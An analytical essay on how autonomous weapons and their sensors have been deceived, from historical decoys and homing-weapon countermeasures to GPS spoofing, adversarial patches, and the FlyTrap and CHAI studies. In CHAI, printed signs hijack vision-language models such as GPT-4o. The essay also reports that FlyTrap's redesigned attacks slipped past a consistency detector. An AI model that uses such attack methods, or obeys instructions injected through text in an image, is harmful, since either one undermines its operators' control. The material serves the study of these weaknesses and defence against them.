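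### Dogs and pigeons in the Second World War

From the 1930s the Soviet Union trained dogs to run under tanks with explosives on their backs, and in 1941 it used them against the invading Germans. Wartime records leave little doubt that the programme existed, and German units warned their men about the dogs, but its results are much less certain. Soviet claims of some 300 destroyed tanks look like propaganda. According to widely repeated accounts, four of the first group of about thirty dogs exploded near German tanks, and six exploded after running back to Soviet trenches. These figures are plausible, but most readers encounter them second-hand. The usual explanation for the dogs' return is that the trainers had used stationary, silent tanks, and that moving tanks with firing guns scared the dogs.

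A more popular explanation, that the dogs went by smell, is too doubtful to serve as evidence of how training goes wrong. In this account, the trainers fed the dogs under Soviet diesel tanks, so in battle the dogs ignored German tanks, which burned petrol, and ran to the familiar Soviet ones. The story appeals to people who work on machine learning because the dogs seem to have learned the wrong cue. But the Red Army did not have diesel tanks in large numbers until about 1940, and most of its tanks in 1941 still ran on petrol. Some dogs may have run to Soviet tanks anyway, since those were the tanks they knew.

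The American psychologist B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to guide a bomb, and later described the work in *Pigeons in a Pelican* (1960). A lens in the bomb's nose projected the scene ahead onto a screen. The pigeon pecked at the target's image, and the position of the pecks steered the bomb. One design carried three birds, so that two could outvote a third that had picked a different ship.

Skinner promoted the pigeons partly because they were hard to jam. They worked by sight, without a radio link or radar echo that an enemy transmitter could interfere with. Officials ended the project in 1944, and a later navy revival also stopped before any pigeon guided a weapon in combat. No one therefore knows whether the birds would have coped with a determined enemy, though a good dummy ship might have fooled them.

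### From elephant drivers to AI operators

In *War Elephants* (2024), Feldman and Dant of the contractor ASRC Federal and Dreany of the US Marine Corps Warfighting Lab use the history of elephants to argue for a different way of running autonomous weapons. They argue that a trained model, like an elephant, is dependable only in situations similar to those it was trained for. They also warn that if every weapon carries the same model, all of them could fail in the same way. A soldier supervising several weapons at once may notice a problem but cannot change the model.

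Their main proposal is to split the soldier's job in two. They credit Pyrrhus with dividing the work on an elephant between a driver who steered and soldiers who fought from a tower on its back. Similarly, specialist AI operators would watch the models on displays that show what is happening inside the neural network, while soldiers supervised the weapons and planned the mission. Each operator would have several models with different designs or training data, ideally running side by side so that the operator could compare them, switch to a better one or shut the AI down.

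Because jamming may cut off the human operators, Feldman and colleagues add a second AI, which they call a mechanical mahout. It learns by shadowing the operators and takes over when the link fails. Conventional rule-based software serves as a further backup, and could withdraw the weapon if the AI behaved oddly or went too long without supervision. If the same anomaly appeared in many of the models at once, all of them would disengage.

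These are design ideas, and the paper reports no trials of them. Using several models is sensible but, as with two sensors, it helps only if they fail on different inputs. The mechanical mahout is also a trained model and could fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors. The rule that makes every weapon disengage is a fallback behaviour, so an opponent who learned how to trigger it could make a whole force withdraw. A commander would still much prefer that to having the weapons attack their own side.

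Drivers often got their elephants drunk before a battle, which made the animals more aggressive and harder to control. Feldman and colleagues infer that weapons should carry models for different levels of aggression, including one with unrestricted targeting for use in "very special conditions" and under direct human control. This goes too far, because the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants applies in those conditions too.

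### Errors in the elephant history

Feldman and colleagues take most of their examples from one modern book, John Kistler's *War Elephants*, and several don't match the ancient sources. To illustrate how a drone swarm might break down, they describe Alexander the Great's army crowding the Persian king Darius's elephants into a narrow space in 331 BC, where the animals lose their drivers and lash out in all directions. Darius had about fifteen elephants at Gaugamela, the battle fought that year, but they play no part in the surviving accounts of the fighting.

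The scene closely resembles Alexander's battle against the Indian king Porus at the Hydaspes in 326 BC. Arrian, in *The Anabasis of Alexander*, describes elephants penned into a narrow space and injuring their own side as much as the enemy. He wrote more than four centuries later but relied on two men who had served under Alexander. Plutarch likewise describes Porus's beaten wings falling back on the elephants in the centre and crowding together with them. Feldman and colleagues mention the Hydaspes as an example of elephants breaking the morale of Alexander's troops, but the same elephants also trampled Porus's men that day.

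They leave the spikes out of their account of Gaza and write that Seleucus rode round the elephants. They also write that the pigs broke the siege of Megara, which neither Polyaenus nor Aelian claims.

The most serious problem is with the paper's example of sabotage. According to Feldman and colleagues, agents of an Indian raja drugged the drinking water of Mahmud of Ghazni's elephants in 1023, and the animals rampaged through Mahmud's camp. In the version told by the Persian-language historian Firishta, the raja offered Mahmud three hundred elephants as part of a peace settlement, then drugged them and sent them riderless into the camp to test the courage of Mahmud's soldiers. The soldiers mounted some of the elephants and drove the others into a wood, where they regained control of them. Both versions include an order to kill the animals if necessary and a retreat to the trees, so they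 probably come from the same story.

If Firishta is right, the drugged elephants belonged to the raja, who used them as a crude weapon or a rough joke, and nobody tampered with an enemy's weapon. Firishta wrote about six hundred years after the event, so his version is also uncertain, but the incident is poor evidence that saboteurs once turned an army's elephants against it. Feldman and colleagues draw a practical conclusion that doesn't depend on the story. If an enemy made one type of autonomous weapon attack its operators, the owner would have to withdraw and inspect every weapon of that type, and the delay could do more harm than the attack.

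### How far the comparison holds

The ancient cases offer little evidence about decoys, because the elephants were not deceived. Those that faced burning pigs perceived a threat and fled, and those at Gaza stopped because spikes had pierced their feet. By contrast, a classifier that mistakes an inflatable tank for a real one carries on with its task. Machines can also break down in groups without anything like an elephant's fear.

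Aelian writes that the Greek city of Sybaris, famous for luxury, taught its horses to dance to pipe music at banquets. When Croton went to war with Sybaris in about 510 BC, he says, it replaced its trumpeters with pipers, who played the dance tune once the armies were within bowshot. The horses threw their riders and danced. Croton had learned of a trained response and supplied the input that triggered it, much as an adversary might with an autonomous weapon. Aelian lived some seven hundred years later, and the story reads like a joke about soft living, so it shows only that people in antiquity understood the idea.

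Caecilius and Caesar drove enemy elephants back into the army behind them by making it worse for the animals to advance than to retreat. They did not need to take control of the animals. The elephants' position near their own troops is a closer parallel to autonomous weapons than their fear is, because any weapon that can change direction near its own troops carries some version of this risk, whatever makes it turn.

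The danger of many units failing together is probably greater with autonomous weapons than it was with elephants. Elephants differed in temperament and experience, so at Zama the same trumpets sent some of them running while others charged. A thousand drones with identical software would be more likely to respond alike. But their owner can correct all of them with one software update, whereas a trainer had to work with each elephant, sometimes for years.

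The surviving stories also give a poor idea of how often countermeasures worked. Ancient authors liked to record elephants trampling their own side, and Polyaenus was compiling a book of successful tricks. Carthage's histories are lost. Historians would also need records of failures to estimate a success rate, and only a few survive. At Asculum in 279 BC, the Romans used wagons fitted with spikes and fire pots against Pyrrhus's elephants, but the elephants still won the battle for Pyrrhus.

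Commanders who knew the weaknesses of elephants kept using them. Seleucus helped to defeat Demetrius's elephants at Gaza in 312 BC by using spikes. Nine years later he gave up large eastern territories to the Indian ruler Chandragupta in return for 500 elephants. At Ipsus in 301 BC he used them to stop Demetrius's cavalry from returning to the battle, which Demetrius's side lost. Elephants remained useful because horses that had never trained with them shied away from them on any battlefield, while spikes worked only if the defender knew where the elephants would charge.

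## What homing weapons of the twentieth century show

While Skinner was still training pigeons to guide a bomb, the German navy began firing torpedoes that steered themselves. They were among the first machines to select targets by a rule, and within weeks Allied ships were towing decoys that matched that rule better than the ships themselves did.

### The acoustic torpedo and the noisemaker

The T-5 torpedo ran straight until it was close enough to detect the noise of a ship's propellers, then turned towards it. A circuit compared the sound from the left and right and swung the rudder towards the louder side. The torpedo did not check that the noise came from a ship. *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo* (Sternhell and Thorndike, 1946), written by two analysts working for the US Navy, describes how the Allies exploited this and openly discusses their wrong guesses.

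The main countermeasure was a noisemaker several times louder than a ship, which the ship towed some distance behind it. The Allies had it ready quickly because they knew from intelligence by the beginning of 1943 that Germany was producing an acoustic torpedo, were studying similar torpedoes themselves, and already used a suitable noisemaker to set off acoustic mines. The American version was in production by July. German submarines first used the torpedo on 20–22 September, against two North Atlantic convoys. They sank three escorts, at least two of them with acoustic torpedoes, and six merchant ships. The British noisemaker, Foxer, became available within two weeks, according to Gregory's *Surface Ships defences*, and escorts had such gear by the end of the year. Influence of History's *FXR to Nixie* (2019) describes three separate families of equipment with a more complicated history,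 although many accounts say the Americans and Canadians copied Foxer.

To design a noisemaker, the Allies had to guess how the torpedo worked. If it could not detect sounds behind it, it might pass a single noisemaker, lose the signal and carry on to the ship. The British therefore towed two side by side. The Americans at first assumed that the torpedo detected sound from all directions, partly because of a prisoner's false report, and chose a single noisemaker, which was much easier to handle. In June 1944 they captured the submarine U-505 with two T-5s aboard. Measurements that August showed that the torpedo was far less sensitive to sound from behind than they had hoped.

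Yet when the Americans ran the captured torpedoes at sea in October, a single noisemaker gave good protection. Its noise affected the torpedo's electronics in an unplanned way, making the torpedo swerve so widely that it never passed directly over the noisemaker. Engineers could not explain this until after the war. The Allies had relied for a year on a countermeasure that worked partly by luck, so an opponent evidently doesn't need to understand a rule fully to exploit it. One torpedo fired from almost straight ahead did hit the ship on its way to the noisemaker, confirming a weakness in the countermeasure.

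By the end of the war in Europe, Allied analysts had attributed 51 hits to acoustic torpedoes, 32 on escorts and other antisubmarine ships and 19 on merchant ships. In seven of the 32 hits on antisubmarine ships, the ship was towing a noisemaker. That low number is weak evidence that noisemakers worked without a count of how many of the ships under attack were towing one. If a fifth of them were, about seven hits would be expected even if noisemakers had no effect. Sternhell and Thorndike call the data "discouraging" because the Allies usually detected a torpedo only when it hit.

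Gregory cites German records of 464 torpedoes fired and 77 hits, about one in six. If the hit count comes from the crews' own reports, it is probably too high, because after the September battle the Germans claimed to have sunk 12 escorts when the real number was three.

The noisemaker's towline also restricted the escort's movements, and the noise interfered with the escort's sonar and warned submarines that it was coming. An escort could wait to use the gear until it detected a submarine, but that was often too late. In seven of the 14 escort incidents up to May 1944, nobody suspected that a submarine was there until it was within 2,500 yards.

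The Germans seem to have responded mostly by changing tactics. According to one report, submarine commanders had orders not to fire a T-5 near a noisemaker unless they were almost directly behind the target. If they obeyed, the noisemaker prevented attacks without having to divert a torpedo. The T-5's designers had already reduced the risk that it would turn back towards the submarine that fired it, by preventing its microphones from steering it for the first 500 metres.

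### Missiles at Latakia, 1973

Israel had to defend its boats against the Soviet-built Styx, a missile it had never been able to examine. The Styx flew towards a target area and then used its own radar to steer towards an echo. Egypt had used it to sink the Israeli destroyer Eilat in 1967. It had twice the range of Israel's Gabriel missile, so an Israeli boat would be exposed for 20 to 30 minutes before it could fire back. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Navy*, the navy's chief electronics officer, Herut Tzemach, tried to imagine what his Soviet counterpart would have put inside the missile. He proposed transmitters to drown out its radar or send it false echoes, and rockets to scatter chaff, clouds of aluminium strips that reflect radar. Mosaic's *How Israel Spirited Five Boats Out of France and Transformed Naval Warfare* (2020) points out that only combat could show whether he had guessed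 correctly.

The battle took place on the night of 6 October 1973, off the Syrian port of Latakia. Syrian missile boats fired first, from beyond Israeli range, and missed. The Israeli force sank five Syrian vessels, three of them missile boats, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Weapon Systems* (1976). Syria and Egypt fired more than 50 Styx missiles at Israeli boats during the war (54, according to the Jerusalem Post), and CIMSEC's *Orit* reports that none hit its intended target.

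Bad luck probably doesn't explain so many misses. If each missile had a one in ten chance of hitting, independently of the others, 54 misses in a row would happen only about once in 300 tries. But the missiles were not really independent, because they had much the same seeker and so were exposed to common-mode failure. The 54 misses are therefore closer to one successful guess by Tzemach than to 54 separate successes.

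Accounts of Latakia differ over whether the Israelis deceived the Syrian missiles or the people who fired them. Jewish Virtual Library describes missiles approaching the Israeli boats, which then fired chaff and switched on their jammers. The Syrians could not intervene, because the Styx was a fire-and-forget weapon, whereas an operator on the launching boat guided the Israeli Gabriel, as Weapons and Warfare notes. But We Are The Mighty's *The Israeli Navy fought the first surface battle between missile boats* says that helicopters had laid chaff clouds beforehand and that the Syrians fired 8 to 12 missiles at the clouds. In that version, the chaff first fooled the people who chose the target. Both may have happened, but only the deception of the missiles is evidence about homing rules.

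Some of the Styx missiles may also have missed for reasons unrelated to Tzemach's equipment. In another battle of the same war, Israeli boats fired 11 missiles at a retreating Egyptian force and hit nothing. According to an official summary quoted by The Jerusalem Post, the missiles missed because the boats fired them during a chase.

Heller's *The Impact of Insignificance* argues that the naval fighting had almost no effect on the outcome of the war but started a revolution in naval technology and tactics. Despite Israel's perfect record in missile defence, Schulte's *An analysis of the historical effectiveness of anti-ship cruise missiles* (1994) concluded from hit rates in combat between 1967 and 1991 that the trend favoured the missile, according to the Center for Maritime Strategy.

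### The loss of Atlantic Conveyor, 1982

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the British carrier group. Each missile flew towards a position supplied by the aircraft, then switched on its own radar and locked on to an echo. The warships fired chaff, and both missiles instead hit Atlantic Conveyor, a container ship that was carrying helicopters and stores and had no chaff of its own. Twelve people died, including the ship's master, Ian North. Because the helicopters were lost, British marines had to cross East Falkland on foot.

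The defence minister Peter Blaker gave Parliament the official explanation that the missiles had found no warship to lock on to and had "unfortunately" picked out Atlantic Conveyor instead, near the limit of the area they were searching (Hansard, 1983). He was answering a question about an admiral's reported statement that the British had deflected missiles aimed at the carrier Hermes, a claim he neither repeated nor denied. Think Defence quotes the official board of inquiry, which found that two missiles struck the ship as it turned to port. It also quotes a sailor who recalled that the chaff "worked for a second" before the missiles locked on again.

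The reconstruction *Atlantic Conveyor*, based on research by Gordon Brooks, suggests that chaff mattered less than the direction each ship was facing. In this account, the pilots aimed at Hermes, and chaff may have briefly distracted the missiles. The missiles then searched again and detected two large ships ahead. Hermes had turned to face them, which minimised its radar echo, while Atlantic Conveyor was swinging side-on and gave a larger one.

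Atlantic Conveyor was turning because Hermes had told it to, probably by mistake. It needed to turn 40 degrees to port to put its stern to the missiles, but Hermes ordered it to steer a course of 040 degrees, which took it much too far round. Neither the admiral in command nor the captain of Hermes could explain the order to Brooks, so it is an inference that someone confused the turn with the course. The admiral had been prepared to lose a merchant ship to save a carrier, but insisted he would never have authorised this turn.

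It is also uncertain whether Hermes was the target. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Falklands* records a signal from Hermes that day reporting that it was, but the captain of the frigate Ambuscade thought the missiles were coming for his ship, because the two ships lay on the same line of sight. Some of the inquiry's witness statements might help settle this, but The National Archives' *Operation Corporate, Falkland Conflict* lists them as closed.

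Whichever account is right, when the missiles lost one echo, they searched for another. A ship that uses a countermeasure to break the first lock therefore protects itself but may endanger a nearby ship. Chaff can also mislead friendly weapons. In 1991, an automatic gun on another American ship fired at chaff and hit the battleship USS Missouri.

The British reported better results against an attack five days later, on 30 May. An official dispatch in The London Gazette (1982) says that Argentine aircraft launched "a number of Exocet missiles" and that the ships evaded them. According to the reconstruction, however, Argentina had only three air-launched Exocets left before it fired two at the carrier group, so it can have had only one for the later attack. The ships probably did escape unharmed, but the dispatch's wording suggests that they evaded several missiles rather than one.

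A missile can hit a bystander without having been diverted by the target's defences. In 2006 Hezbollah fired two missiles from the Lebanese coast. One hit a small merchant ship and the other hit the Israeli corvette Hanit, which carried an unusually large supply of chaff and decoys. The U.S. Naval Institute (2006) reported indications that Hezbollah had fired the first missile high to distract the corvette's defences. If so, Hezbollah's own tactic, rather than the Hanit's decoys, led to the hit on the merchant ship.

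### Radar crews who switched off

The United States used an early radar-seeking missile, the Shrike, over North Vietnam in the 1960s. North Vietnamese crews found that the missile usually missed if they switched off their radar in time, because it had no signal to follow. Unlike a noisemaker or chaff, this countermeasure required no new equipment. But the American pilots often wanted only to stop the crew from guiding its own missiles, and switching off the radar did that.

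Designers responded by making later missiles store the radar's last known position, so that they could keep flying towards it if the radar switched off. The British ALARM missile, which entered service in time for the 1991 Gulf War, could also hang from a parachute and wait for the radar to start again. Both improvements added new rules with their own weaknesses. A missile that stores a position works well against a fixed radar but can miss one that has driven away, and a missile under a parachute cannot wait for long.

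Yugoslav air-defence crews used their radars sparingly during NATO's 78-day air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, partly because they feared radar-seeking missiles. Benjamin Lambeth, in the RAND study *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (2001), reports that NATO fired more than 700 of these missiles but could confirm the destruction of only three of about 25 mobile batteries of one important type. Keeping their radars off helped the crews survive, but they gave up many chances to shoot and brought down only two piloted NATO aircraft in about 38,000 flights.

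A radar-seeking missile that loses its signal can hit something other than its target. In late April 1999, a stray missile of this kind hit a house near Sofia in Bulgaria, which was not at war. It killed nobody, and it is unclear whether it strayed because a radar had stopped transmitting.

### The tanks of Kosovo

The Yugoslav army also protected itself with decoys, including dummy tanks, guns and bridges, and hid much of its real equipment in villages and woods. NATO pilots flew mostly above 15,000 feet to avoid anti-aircraft fire, so even a crude decoy could fool them.

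Nobody has settled how much Yugoslav equipment the bombing destroyed. US General Henry Shelton gave the first set of figures below as the campaign ended. General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, gave a lower set in September after a team visited the sites. In May 2000 *The Kosovo Cover-Up*, a Newsweek article by John Barry and Evan Thomas, reported that an unpublished US Air Force investigation had found that far less equipment had been destroyed.

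| Count | Tanks | Armoured personnel carriers | Guns and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelton, June 1999 | about 120 | about 220 | up to 450 |
| Clark, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Air Force investigation, as reported by Newsweek | 14 | 18 | 20 |

Decoys may explain only part of the gap between 93 tanks and 14. Clark's team accepted some strikes based on cockpit video, satellite pictures and interviews with pilots, even where it found no wreck. NATO argued that the Yugoslavs had removed many damaged vehicles before investigators arrived. Critics replied that removing so many tanks would have left more traces. Pilots may also have hit the same tank twice, or bombed one that was already wrecked. The low count is closer to what people could see on the ground, but it would miss any tank the Yugoslavs had towed away. None of the three counts measures how many bombs NATO dropped on decoys.

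A pilot or an airborne controller chose many of these targets by looking at an image and deciding that it showed a tank. A laser-guided bomb that hits a dummy tank has worked correctly, because it is designed to go where the laser points. Kosovo is therefore mainly evidence about human judgement from high altitude. The decoy arithmetic is the same whether a person or a program makes the mistake, but software's error rate may be very different, and the Kosovo figures don't measure it.

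### Counting misses

These records are especially valuable because the opponents were real and sunken ships are fairly easy to count. The Syrian crews at Latakia wanted to sink the boats in front of them, and no test range can fully reproduce an enemy who is choosing when to fire and trying to survive.

Misses are much harder to interpret, because weapons often miss without any help from the enemy. In a 1968 review, the US Navy's Naval Air Systems Command found that American air-to-air missiles had achieved about one kill for every ten attempts to fire in Southeast Asia. It looked for the causes in how the services bought and used the missiles. If a new countermeasure had appeared over Vietnam that year, its inventors could easily have claimed credit for the existing failure rate of nine in ten. To measure its effect, they would have needed to compare similar shots with and without it, as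 the Americans did with the captured torpedoes.

Secrecy also distorts the record. Schulte's thesis was unclassified, but the US Navy's postgraduate school did not release it to the public until 2009, 15 years after he wrote it. A military that finds a dependable trick has good reason to keep quiet about it, so the published cases may over-represent tricks that opponents had already worked out and, like the elephant stories, successes.

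The seekers were very simple by current standards. The T-5 compared the loudness of two signals, and the Styx steered towards a radar echo. Neither was trained on examples to recognise a ship. A camera-guided drone with a trained model would ignore a noisemaker and probably would not mistake chaff for a truck. These records cannot show what errors such a drone would make.

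## Laboratory and field experiments on sensors and targeting models

Experimenters can investigate why a system fails by changing one thing at a time and repeating the test, whereas navies that faced homing weapons rarely knew why a particular shot had missed. Experimenters have tested satellite-navigation receivers, image-recognition models and complete drones this way, but most of these systems were civilian, and the experimenters usually knew much more about them than an enemy would.

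### False satellite signals at White Sands

On 19 June 2012, a team led by Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin made a hovering drone drop towards the ground at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico by sending it counterfeit GPS signals. Six months earlier, Iran had captured a CIA surveillance drone, and an Iranian engineer had claimed that false coordinates tricked it into landing. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) calls this claim highly questionable, because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals, which are extremely hard to imitate. The team wanted to know how hard it would be to trick a drone that relied on open civil signals.

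The US Department of Homeland Security agreed to the spoofing test on condition that the team supplied its own drone, according to WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs*. The team used an unmodified $80,000 helicopter drone of a type flown by police forces. The drone hovered about 18 metres above the desert, 620 metres from the transmitter, and its receiver accepted the false signals immediately. When the signals indicated that the drone was climbing, the autopilot descended to compensate. A safety pilot stood by to take over.

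The drone also carried an altimeter, but this didn't protect it. Its software took height from the altimeter, not GPS, but still used the GPS reading of vertical speed to predict the drone's next position, which was enough to corrupt the estimate. A designer who checked only whether the drone relied on GPS for its height would have missed this weakness.

Shepard and colleagues had captured every civil receiver they had tried, but steering a drone was much harder. The operator had to know the drone's true position to within metres at every moment and anticipate how the autopilot would react, so the team achieved only short periods of control. They managed this with a drone they owned, and they knew exactly where its controller had told it to hover, which an enemy might not know. Making a drone crash was far easier than steering it. In 2013 the group used false signals to lead a 65-metre yacht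 off course in the Mediterranean, with the owner's consent.

### Defences against false signals

A month after the drone test, Humphreys (2012), in *Taking It to the House*, told a congressional subcommittee that no defence was foolproof but that affordable ones would make spoofing much harder. One was a digital signature in the satellite's message, which lets a receiver check who produced the message. Europe's Galileo system began offering such signatures as an operational service in July 2025, and an experimental American satellite launched that August is testing a similar feature for GPS. A signature doesn't prove when a message was sent, so an attacker can still mislead a receiver by recording genuine signals and rebroadcasting them.

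Other receivers check for physical signs of a fake signal. Real satellites are spread across the sky, so a receiver with several antennas can detect a fake when all its signals come from one direction. The extra antennas add cost and weight, which matter on a cheap drone. Software can also check for distortions in the signal, but reflections from buildings cause similar ones, so a strict setting produces false alarms.

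Shepard and colleagues recommended pairing spoofing detection with a way to fly without GPS, because a drone that stops using GPS when it detects spoofing would otherwise be lost. One option is to navigate by camera, as the Russian V2U does. This has become more attractive since navigation spoofing became common in Ukraine, but it makes the drone depend on an image-recognition system, which has its own weaknesses.

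### What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a trained model misreads it. In the standard definition, the alteration must stay within a set limit. If f(x) is the label that a model gives to an image x, an adversarial example is an image x + δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the change, ‖δ‖ is its size and ε is the largest size allowed. Researchers often limit how much any one pixel may change, so that a person would still see the same object. A targeted attack must also make the model give a particular wrong label, which is harder.

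A tiny change to each pixel can have a large effect because a model adds up evidence from many pixels. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and outputs "tank" if the total is above zero. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.02 is hard to see. Changing every pixel by that amount in the direction that lowers the total reduces it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by only about 0.02. This is why a model can classify images correctly despite ordinary noise and still misclassify one after a deliberate change that a person would barely notice.

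In 2013 researchers showed that small changes to an image could make a model misclassify it. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that this happens because models, though more complicated than linear functions, behave enough like them for many small changes in the input to add up to a large change in the output. In 2017 others showed that a printed sticker could also cause misclassification, and in 2018 a team made a plastic turtle that a model classified as a rifle.

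Unlike a digital pattern, a physical one can be easy to see, but it covers only part of the scene and must still work after printing, in sunlight and as the camera moves. Its success rate therefore means little unless the experimenters report the distances and angles at which they measured it.

### Why an attack on one model can work on another

An attacker who cannot obtain a weapon's model can train a substitute and use it to prepare the attack. Models that learn the same task from similar data tend to rely on similar cues, including some that people don't notice. A change that misleads the substitute may therefore also mislead the original, an effect researchers call transfer.

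In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report for the US Department of Defense, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) measured how much an attacker's knowledge matters. They attacked a simple model that sorted small photographs into ten classes, such as ships and dogs, with 73% accuracy.

| What the attacker knew | Model's accuracy under attack |
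|---|---|
| Everything, including the trained model | 8% |
| The training data and the design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Keeping the training data and the design secret helped very little in this experiment. An attacker who knew neither cut accuracy to 20%, even with blurred training data. But the attacker could change every pixel directly, which nobody can do to a scene in front of a camera. The photographs were also so uniform that the attacker could easily build a substitute model.

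RAND also tried keeping spare models in reserve, so that the owner could replace one that an enemy had stolen. RAND trained each of three models on a third of the data, and under attack by someone with no inside knowledge they scored 10–12%, worse than the single model's 18%. This is a problem for proposals such as Feldman and colleagues' set of alternative models, unless the owner has plenty of data for each model.

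### Printed patterns seen from the air

The same RAND team then tested its attack outdoors. A drone filmed a Jeep driving through desert and scrub from heights of up to 120 metres, with and without printed patterns on or near the vehicle. The team had full knowledge of the three detection models. In digital tests the patterns cut detection to almost nothing. In the field they disrupted detection at low altitude but stopped working once the drone was above about 30 metres, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern clearly.

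Distance is a severe problem for these patterns because an object ten times as far away covers only a hundredth as many pixels. Zhang and colleagues estimated that hiding something from distant surveillance aircraft would take patterns at least the size of football fields. The models also made mistakes without any attack. One often labelled the unpatterned Jeep a building because it had been trained on satellite pictures of towns.

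An attack drone ends its flight much closer than 30 metres to its target, so the altitude limit is less reassuring for the final approach than for surveillance. By then, however, the drone may already have locked on. CSIS reports that software used in Ukraine recognises vehicles at an average of one kilometre. If the drone's software does the same, a pattern too fine to see at that range could affect it only if it keeps checking what it is following.

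Two studies from 2026 also found a gap between digital and field results. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) tested printed patterns on and around a car. Patterns around the car worked best digitally, reducing the detector's confidence by up to 85.5%. Outdoors, patterns on the roof worked better, reducing confidence by roughly 66% to 80%. This is a substantial reduction, but it hides a car only if the score falls below the threshold the owner has set. The researchers also knew everything about the detector, an older design called YOLOv3. Simulating bad weather while preparing the patterns did not reliably improve them.

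*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) compared each decal with a control of the same size, because any object stuck on a vehicle hides part of it. In simulation, most of the decals' apparent success against detectors came from the presence of an object. No decal beat its control by more than 2.6 percentage points against any of the four detectors. The decals did better against some models that label every pixel of an image.

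The physical test found no sign that the printed decals worked, but it could rule out only success rates above 13.3%. The simulated rate was 12.1%, so the test was too small to show that the simulation was wrong. For comparison, 21 independent tries with no successes are still consistent with a true rate of about 13%.

### Heat and radar

*Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) reports one of the highest recent success rates, 92.59% in physical experiments, for patches that change how people appear to thermal cameras. The attack also transferred well across the nine detectors and five sets of images used in digital tests. This is evidence that changing the sensor does not by itself remove the problem. However, the experiments tested the detection of pedestrians by street-level cameras, and the results may not hold for a target such as a running engine seen from above.

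The evidence on radar still comes mostly from computer experiments. *SAIPAS* (2025) reports that a simulated arrangement of reflectors, designed with full knowledge of the target-recognition model, fooled it 69.1% of the time as the viewing angle changed. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) criticize earlier radar attacks for neglecting physical constraints, but claim only that their own attack has strong potential to be carried out in the physical world.

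RAND's radar experiment was also simulated, but it went further by testing whether retraining a model could counter the deception. Adding reflectors to vehicles cut the model's combined score for finding and identifying them from 57 to 32, while reflectors scattered at random had no effect. After the researchers retrained the model on images that included vehicles with reflectors, its score returned to 56. Reflectors also make bright spots that could reveal the vehicle to a second sensor or a human analyst.

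The 69.1% success rate was measured against a model that never changes, so it is weak evidence of how long the method would keep working. To test that, *SAIPAS* would need an equivalent of RAND's last step.

### FlyTrap and drones that follow people

Many consumer drones can follow a person automatically. The software draws a box round the person in the video, and the drone flies so that the box stays the same size, moving closer if it shrinks. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) exploited this behaviour with a printed umbrella. The box shrank to a small part of the umbrella, so the drone approached as if the person had moved away.

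The researchers first tested six umbrella designs against four tracking models that they knew completely. An experimenter carried the drone forward instead of flying it, starting from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres and stopping when the tracking box returned to its original size. Every design brought the drone within 9 metres every time. The researchers took that distance as the range of a net gun, although the shortest start was already inside it. They counted coming within half a metre as a crash, which two designs achieved from every starting distance and the other four never did.

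The team then flew three commercial drones whose software it did not know, ten times each.

| Drone | Starting distance | Result over ten flights |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 metres | Within 9 metres in six, within 6 metres in three, no crashes |
| DJI Neo | about 2 metres | Six crashes |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 metres | Eight crashes |

Six successes in ten flights are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. But the effect was real, since a plain black umbrella produced no reaction in ten tests, and an umbrella with similar colours but a different pattern also failed.

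Only one of the team's umbrellas worked on the commercial drones. The patterns also transferred poorly between the known models. On a demanding frame-by-frame measure, the designs that worked best against the model they were made for averaged 53.6% on that model and 4.0% on others. A less specialised version averaged 33.9% on its own model and 13.1% on others. An opponent may therefore have to choose between a pattern that works very well on one model and a weaker one that works on several.

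Range mattered less than in RAND's test, because these drones follow people from about 20 metres at most. The umbrellas worked up to that distance, and some still had an effect at 30 or 40 metres in recorded video. In simulation, the effect held when the umbrella was turned up to about 10 degrees away from the camera, but it was much weaker at 30 degrees.

Xie and colleagues also tested software meant to detect such attacks by checking whether a tracked object behaves consistently. One program flagged 60.7% of the ordinary attacks, but only 2.8% of those redesigned to evade the check. Another caught about half of the redesigned attacks, but it also flagged two thirds of ordinary umbrellas.

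The researchers reported the weakness to the manufacturers before publishing. In military use, it applies most directly to surveillance drones, which an opponent could lure close enough to capture and examine. Luring an attack drone closer would not protect anyone, because the drone is already trying to reach its target.

### CHAI and written signs

Vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and reply in words, can also misread a scene by treating writing in it as an instruction. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether signs could override the decisions of systems built on two such models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL2.5. The attacker could not see inside either model but could query it and knew the instructions its owner had given it.

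The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The first three rows give results for pictures that the researchers had not used when preparing the signs.

| Task | GPT-4o, no attack | GPT-4o, attack | InternVL, no attack | InternVL, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof for a drone to land on | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a police car from a drone | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
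| Choosing a car's next move | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small robot car, sign to one side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

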